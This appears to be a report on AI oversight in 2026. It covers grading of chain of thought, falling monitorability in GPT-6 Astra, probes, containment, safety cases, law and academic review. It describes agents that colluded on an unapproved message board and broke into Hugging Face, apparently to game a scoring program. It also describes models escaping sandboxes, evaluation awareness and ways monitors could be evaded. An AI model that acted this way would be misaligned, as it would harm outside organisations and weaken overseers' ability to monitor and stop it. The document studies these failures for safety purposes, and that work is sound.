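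OpenAI's rule is that graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning should not see the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if training rewards only the results, a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning hide bad intentions. He adds that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to prevent rivals from copying it.

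Companies have broken the rule by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes one case, in which OpenAI built a system to scan past training runs and found that some graders had received the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the rewards, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score.

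Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It is still concerned about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in one attempt in 1,000, and the grader penalizes the model only for those mentions. If the grader received 1.5% of the attempts, it would penalize the model about 15 times in a million attempts, or 150 times in a run of ten million. That might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal, without changing its general monitorability score. OpenAI's experiments tested other kinds of change to the reasoning, so they do not rule this out.

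Anthropic had larger lapses. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. One of them, Opus 4.6, also had a separate error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. For an older model, Opus 4, the company seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

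Redwood argues that someone could probably have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% were faulty, the chance of seeing none would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, so developers also need automatic tests. One is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. Redwood acknowledges that the lapses were less serious because Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its safety claims.

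Even if developers followed the norm perfectly, other parts of training could still make a model's reasoning misleading. Training a model's answers can change how it reasons, because the two may not be fully separate in the model. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on misleading habits. Redwood thinks either effect could matter more than accidentally grading a small amount of reasoning.

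### GPT-6 Astra

After The Information reported that Astra used looping, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

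OpenAI's tests of Astra, published with the model on 3 September 2026, found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The decrease came mainly from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when both models reasoned at length. A monitor given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but one given everything generally did worse.

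Astra also weakened both of the reasons Korbak gave for expecting monitoring to work:

- The UK's AI Security Institute measured the length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that a model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. It rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.
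- OpenAI tested whether models could follow arbitrary instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had earlier welcomed low scores on the second kind of test. That reassurance was out of date within a few model generations.

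Astra sometimes avoided detection when instructed to. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the most complex forms of misbehaviour should still leave a trace. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to misbehave, and it does not show that Astra tries to avoid monitoring in normal use.

OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes, including looping, did not cause the increase in control, and fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning took place. Control grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people, which developers do have to supervise. However, outsiders can't separate these explanations, because OpenAI's monitorability results include no comparison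 with an otherwise identical model without loops, and looping could itself improve the ability to work without written reasoning.

If OpenAI is right, a developer can follow the norm on grading and limit hidden computation but still lose monitorability as its models improve. The recommendation to measure monitorability has held up better than the list of methods to avoid, because measurements showed a decline whose cause is still unclear.

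OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because the model respected security and safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. This reasoning is partly circular, because those test results are harder to trust when the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor. Developers read the chain of thought partly to find out whether a model has recognised a test. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo therefore did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence of alignment.

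OpenAI promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit in the system card. Until it does, the promise restrains the company much less than a threshold fixed before the next training run would.

### Training on signals from a model's internals

If the written reasoning becomes less useful, developers can look at the network's internal activity instead. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the hidden state, such as one that accompanies deception. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI already uses classifiers of this kind in monitoring. Pachocki also wants to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals.

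Those uses don't change the monitored model's weights. A more controversial step is to train the model to lower the probe's reading. This is attractive because a probe might detect a fault that never appears in an answer, and training could then correct it. Output-based rewards can't do this if the grader rates a deceptive answer as highly as an honest one.

The objection is the same as for the chain of thought. Redwood warns that training against either the reasoning or internal measurements substantially sacrifices their value for monitoring. An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose a model deceives to the degree a + b, where a and b are two internal signals, and the task reward is highest when a + b = 1. The developer penalises what the probe detects:

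- If the probe detects both signals, the total score might be −(a + b − 1)² − 4(a + b)². Training then lowers a + b to 0.2, and the model becomes much less deceptive.
- If the probe detects only a, the score is −(a + b − 1)² − 4a². The best result is a = 0 and b = 1. The probe reads zero, but the model is as deceptive as before.

The two sides largely disagree about which case is more realistic. Supporters can point out that a probe may be harder to fool than a text monitor, because the model must represent information somewhere to use it. Opponents reply that nobody knows all the places where a large network can represent something, and that a failure would be harder to notice than in text. For example, the toxic-character feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o sometimes gave an early warning of misalignment. Training a model to suppress that feature might remove the misalignment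 or only the warning.

A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them to check the result. This check would be more useful if the reserved probes detected the fault through a different signal from the probes used in training. If the developer kept changing the training until the reserved probes gave good results, those probes would gradually become training targets too. Researchers can also train small models with and without a probe penalty and compare them, measuring deception by its effects. Such experiments are a better response than a complete ban, but they do not justify using the method on a model whose safety depends on the same probes.

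### Objections and replies

Following the norm puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for the largest models, a company that refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. It would also lose some protection from competitors, who find it harder to train their own models on another model's reasoning when that reasoning is hidden.

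Supporters of the norm can answer that developers have options between full latent reasoning and none. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power when people use it. A company might reasonably accept that tradeoff for agents with access to sensitive systems but not for a model that translates menus. Keeping graders away from the reasoning takes far fewer resources, so that part of the norm is much easier to defend than a restriction on architecture. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most faulty training environments would have taken one person at Anthropic a couple of weeks.

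Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, disputes that looping is a serious threat. He calls it a tiny architectural tweak and says that it does not necessarily obscure the chain of thought. A block of 32 layers looped twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model, which nobody considers a breach of the norm. This is a good reason not to ban looping by name, but it does not remove the concern about models with hundreds of loops, which would be much cheaper to build than ordinary models of the same depth. A rule could instead limit the hidden computation per token, or require a minimum score on monitorability tests.

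People who believe they can see a model's intentions in its chain of thought may also relax other safeguards, and a misleading chain of thought would then be worse than none. Astra makes this objection stronger than it was in 2025. Still, OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, even though they missed some things. Removing this imperfect evidence would help only if developers replaced it with something better.

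*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that, to limit overconfidence, developers who use a model's written reasoning as evidence of safety should also test which dangerous tasks it can do without writing any. If a monitor found no problems in the reasoning, that would then count as evidence only for tasks that require written reasoning. By this standard, developers can rely on monitoring the reasoning for fewer tasks with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

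Nobody enforces the norm. Outsiders cannot see what a company's graders receive, and they learned of the accidental breaches because the companies disclosed them. Redwood thought OpenAI's account was reasonable for readers who trusted the company, but said it would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI had presented its evidence selectively. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and it has proposed making monitorability part of a shared safety threshold. Published scores would show a large decline in monitorability, but they could miss the rare omissions that worried Redwood. A reviewer would need access to the training system to check whether a company follows the rule on graders.

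The last objection is that one defector is enough to undermine the norm, because a company that can offer the same performance for half the price will put pressure on everyone else to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2025 paper, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Raschka names Nanbeige 4.2 as the first notable model with published weights to use looping, so the technique has already spread beyond OpenAI.

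One company breaking this norm would do less damage than one lab creating mirror bacteria, because a single opaque model does not make other companies' models unreadable. Customers and regulators could still insist on monitorable models for sensitive work, but that would not stop an opaque model from causing harm elsewhere or from giving its developer an advantage that persuades others to follow. Kokotajlo therefore urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with detailed technical specifications.

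## Approving and containing a large training run

When a model's written reasoning reveals less about its intentions, its developer has more reason to work out what could go wrong before starting a large run. In the summer of 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. For years, most companies had made their strictest safety decision at release, because a model seemed unlikely to harm outsiders who couldn't use it.

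From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which resembles reward hacking.

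On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta soon disclosed a similar break-in, which *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) attributes to an outside testing company's mistake in setting up the test.

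A review just before release would have come too late to prevent any of this. The tests also added to the danger. To measure whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, and then everyone else's safety depends on the barriers around the test.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the remaining jobs one by one.

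On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model was dangerous, in line with the weak precautionary principle.

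On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused any part of AI development over safety before. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

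Anthropic at first suggested that it did not need such a pause, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing only some environments let other training continue, but the company has to know which environments are dangerous.

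On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October.

During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February but had not released a new version.

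The September pause therefore showed that the August repairs had left serious gaps. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may still exist, and a more capable model might find it.

### Containment and monitoring

OpenAI now puts several barriers around a training run. A sandbox limits which files and programs the model can use. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, separates the model's work from the real machine underneath. Network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

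In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that no single compromised job or service could open a way to the internet. A month later, one configuration error gave a model limited internet access. The affected run may not have had all the new controls, because OpenAI was still moving jobs to the new environments in August. Still, the incident shows why reviewers should check the design and also ask for tests of the environment a run will actually use.

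Cutting off internet access also limits what a model can practise. A model learning to do web research, for example, needs saved pages instead of live ones. The computer that supplies those pages becomes another target, and OpenAI recommends attacking it in tests, along with every other service the model can reach.

Before July, OpenAI monitored its largest reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of its most capable models, but not every training or test run that used tools. In August it started requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. If they detect a possible problem, more powerful AI investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

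OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass before anyone orders a stop.

IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. It works in the shared system that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take about 360 actions if people spend an hour deciding whether to stop it, but only three or four in the 35 seconds after the order. Most of the remaining danger therefore comes from the time people take to decide.

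OpenAI has removed that delay for models that reach the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects such access.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, which is the use of the model to produce output. The increase for a whole run is smaller, about 14% if inference takes 70% of the run's computing power. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek.

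OpenAI also reports that the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The delays can affect safety researchers too, since they need the same models and clusters. OpenAI prioritized safety researchers' work when it moved jobs to the new environments.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of tall buildings have since used it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method to AI developers and says they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

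The developer begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. It supports the claim with evidence, such as test results and design records, and with an argument for why the evidence is relevant. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. The developer must answer each defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or admit that some doubt remains.

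Suppose a developer wants to try a new reinforcement learning method in which agents work for days on software projects and a program scores the results. The developer asks for approval to do the first tenth of a large run. Its main claim is that the model won't cause serious harm outside the training cluster during that part of the run. The table lists three supporting claims, with evidence invented for this example.

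| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks rarely reward the model for breaking out | Reviewers checked 300 of 50,000 tasks and found no such reward | The sample can't rule out a fault in 1% of tasks, or 500 in all | Scan every task automatically |
| A model that tries to break out will fail | A checkpoint attacked the barriers for a week without success | The model may become better at hacking during the run | Repeat the attack with newer checkpoints |
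| Staff will stop an escape before it does serious harm | The monitor caught 90 of 100 staged escapes | The staged escapes may resemble past incidents too closely | Ask a separate team to design new ones |

The argument is that harm requires all three protections to fail. Suppose the reviewers estimate that 2% of serious attempts would get past the barriers and that the monitor would miss 10% of those. The chance that a serious attempt succeeds unnoticed is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. But this assumes that the monitor detects successful escapes as reliably as staged ones. If skilful attempts are harder to detect, and the monitor misses half of those that get past the barriers, the chance rises to 1 in 100.

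Next, the reviewers consider how often the model will try to escape. If faulty tasks lead to 1,000 serious attempts, they should expect between 2 and 10 unnoticed escapes and refuse approval. If scanning the tasks reduces the attempts to 10, the expected number of unnoticed escapes falls to between 0.02 and 0.1. Whether that is low enough depends on the damage one escape could do. The figures are guesses, but writing them down lets the developer see that correcting the tasks would help more than a slightly better monitor would.

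Approval for the first tenth would not cover the rest of the run. The case also does not cover how the trained model would behave later, so staff would need another case before using it for real work. Apollo Research is assessing claims of that wider kind at OpenAI. According to thezvi, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The decline in Astra's monitorability is an obvious reason to doubt the last claim.

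### OpenAI's September guidelines

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

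The technical recommendations start with the training tasks. People and AI agents would review the data, and developers would adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Graders would not see the model's reasoning. These checks could remove many rewards for hacking, but emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show that data can pass a review and still have harmful effects.

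The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' records in storage where nobody can change an entry once it is written. After an incident, investigators could trust that neither an agent nor a careless employee had edited the evidence. Live monitoring should catch nearly all misbehaviour (high recall), even though this will produce more false alarms.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a recommendation that a training run stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it in time. It also reports that if a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to trace everything they used it for, including generating data or grading other models. Because of subliminal learning, deleting the faulty model would not correct a successor already trained on its output.

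In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says a company should also collect dissents as pre-mortems before approving a run. In a pre-mortem, people assume a project has failed and explain how it happened. This gives employees a legitimate reason to describe problems they might otherwise keep to themselves, and a written version lets investigators check later whether managers ignored a warning.

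Several senior leaders should review the safety case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. OpenAI also recommends holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. These are stronger checks than the one in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers.

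Extra vetoes are more useful when reviewers judge independently. If each of three independent reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But reviewers who all rely on the same summary from the training team may overlook the same flaw. Vetoes can also block safe runs. If each of the three independent reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of safe runs, together they would block about 27%.

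After an incident, the company should find the cause, explain how it detected the problem or why it failed to, and publish the findings. OpenAI has published accounts of the Hugging Face attack and the September escape, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The next table separates what OpenAI has reported doing from what it has only recommended. IT之家 reported in September that work to implement the recommendations had begun.

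| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Training without live internet access | In force |
| Monitoring reinforcement learning that uses tools | In force for the most capable models |
| Attacking its own containment with AI agents | In force |
| Stopping output within 35 seconds of an order | In force for research jobs |
| Stopping automatically when a model reaches the internet | In force |
| Stopping automatically after any unanswered high-priority alert | Recommended |
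| Safety cases | In use, but full rigour remains an aspiration |
| Reviews of data and graders, and unchangeable records | Recommended |
| Written dissents and vetoes for several leaders | Recommended |
| Publishing incident findings | Done for some major incidents; recommended as a standard step |

Most of the evidence that these measures are in force comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research tested some of its internal safeguards in a pilot review and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

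thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but doubts that they would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give vetoes to board members and technical staff too, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. He also wants companies to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. OpenAI's severity ratings for its long-running model had this weakness.

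The guidelines do not specify how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should first guarantee that its training will not interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Heelan's rule is simpler and protects outsiders better, although a strict guarantee would be as hard to prove as the harmlessness that the strong precautionary principle requires.

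A system of written dissent also depends on employees feeling safe using it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the three warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. A company could reduce that fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a dissent submitted through the approval process.

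### Criticism of AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. Most published AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because test flights ended without a crash.

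They want managers to consider possible harms before building a new architecture, such as one that performs better but obscures the chain of thought. OpenAI faced that kind of choice when it considered looping for Astra. A case written at the start could have compared looping with the next-best design before the company committed to either.

They also criticise the reasoning in some published cases. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why passing those tests should rule out other attacks. The TGN1412 trial relied on a similar unexamined inference from monkeys to people.

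Another objection is that researchers divide safety cases into separate parts, such as one for pretraining, although each stage affects the next. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier than a safety case for deployment, but they cover only reinforcement learning. In the Anthropic reward hacking study, a reviewer who looked only at the reinforcement learning tasks would have missed the earlier training documents that described the hacks.

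Feakins and his colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Arguing for a conclusion can make people overlook evidence against it, especially if they need approval to continue their work. Feakins and his colleagues answer that a good safety case should involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

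They also dispute some AI researchers' suggestion that an organisation's culture matters mainly in cases for less capable systems. They think a careful organisation matters more when the system is more capable and less transparent. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar complaint about AI companies when he resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he criticised the culture of hurrying from launch to launch and wanted backup systems like those in nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

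The best argument for writing even an incomplete safety case is that it exposes gaps that would otherwise stay hidden. If a developer writes that no single failure can give a model internet access, a reviewer can ask which tests support the claim and whether they cover every cluster. Those questions might have exposed the configuration error that OpenAI discovered in September, after a model had already used it. Without a written claim, each team might assume that another has checked.

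This defence works only if somebody looks for the gaps and has the power to act on them. An incomplete safety case can do harm if managers treat it as proof that the run is safe, or if only the training team reads it. It is more useful if it lists known gaps next to the main claim and approval expires at the next checkpoint. Even then, it may miss a hazard that none of the reviewers has thought of.

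### What the law requires before release

The main laws on frontier AI focus on models that companies release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

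Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories write a safety framework and normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market. They also promise to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. This promise is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a developer to stop training, but the company judges the risks by its own criteria. The Commission can demand that a company reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict or recall a model on the market. Its power to halt a training run is doubtful, because the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

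California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 does not require developers to get state approval before training or releasing a model.

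SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, so a promise to pause could become enforceable if a company includes it in one. How the promise would apply depends on which document contains it. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. The second document covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight, but it does not cover most of what happens during a training run.

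New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this prohibition, so it relies mainly on disclosure and penalties. It does not give the state power to approve or stop a training run either.

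OpenAI voluntarily told the White House when it slowed Astra's development in August. At the time, American lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. A court order could stop training even if no AI law provides for it, but thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit, and others thought it might conflict with constitutional free speech protections.

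OpenAI has since proposed a stricter common standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the standard or what role governments would have.

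## Review and publication in academic and open-model research

The safeguards at large companies, and the laws that apply to those companies, hardly affect a university group testing a new training method on a small model. Many methods start this way. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested training on tasks the model sets for itself, using models with a few billion weights.

A small experiment seldom puts anyone outside the laboratory at risk. A model with a few hundred million weights and no network connection can do little damage, whatever behavior it learns. Publishing the method can create much more risk, because other people can then use it with more computing power and connect the resulting model to real systems. Once others have read about the method, the researchers can't withdraw it, even if they delete their own model.

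The danger added by publishing a training method depends partly on how soon others would have found it. If a company would have discovered it within six months, secrecy delays the hazard by six months at most. During that time, safety researchers who don't know about the method can't study it.

### A small study of latent reasoning

Suppose a university group trains a model with 100 million weights to solve logic puzzles by latent reasoning, without writing down its steps. The model can only solve puzzles, so the experiment is harmless. But if the method works, a company could build it into an agent with access to confidential files, and a monitor would have much less of the agent's reasoning to read. Research on looped models was public before OpenAI used looping in GPT-6 Astra, although outsiders can't tell how much the company relied on that research.

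The group should still publish. Other researchers have already described similar methods, so withholding one paper would hardly slow anyone down. The group can do more good by measuring how much harder its method makes a model to monitor. It could train a second model of the same size to write out its steps, give both models puzzles with a misleading hint, and report how often a monitor can tell that each model followed the hint. This would take only a few more training runs that use little compute. The result might not hold for a much larger model, but a company that wanted to scale up the method would know what to test.

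### A recipe for training on scattered computers

A recipe for training a model on computers in many places raises a different problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters of chips, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes its own computers.

Both are difficult because the chips need to exchange updates constantly, several times a second in an ordinary data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research institute calculates how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. For a model with 671 billion weights, sending and receiving one update would take

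2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training such a model takes about 235,000 updates, or roughly 5,000 years at that speed.

In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then the sites average their changes and start again from the result. This cuts communication 500-fold, with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

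The decentralised models trained so far are no more dangerous than others that anyone can download. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, about level with an ordinary open model with 1.5 billion. The concern is that better training methods could produce more dangerous models. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 398*, points out that much AI policy is based on the assumption that governments can control AI by watching large data centres. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised models could be harder to shut down, but they also see benefits, including training on private data that its owners would not otherwise share and less concentration of power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents enabling smaller groups to train capable models as a goal.

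Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest ordinary ones. Decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year and ordinary ones fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips, and it does not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade.

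A university group that improves on DiLoCo has little reason to keep the general method secret. Google DeepMind has already published the central idea, and large companies want it for ordinary reasons such as coping with broken hardware. But software designed to hide a training run from inspectors would be used mainly for evasion, so the group should get outside advice before releasing it, even if the model trained as a demonstration was harmless.

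### Why human-subjects boards rarely help

At American universities, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research that could harm its participants. A study of a training method usually has no human participants, so many boards decline to review it. When a board does review such a study, federal rules say it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues quote this rule in *ESR* (2021) to explain why they set up a separate Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University.

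### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford researchers who apply for certain AI grants must submit a short statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. They are instructed to imagine that someone else builds on the work or that a company outside their control copies it. Academics from several fields read the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the review.

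In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. Early on, some researchers named a risk and then argued it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to describe specific countermeasures.

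Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a specific change. One planned to rebuild a study of buildings and well-being around privacy.

These results are encouraging for a process that requires about a page of writing. But they are self-reported, nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

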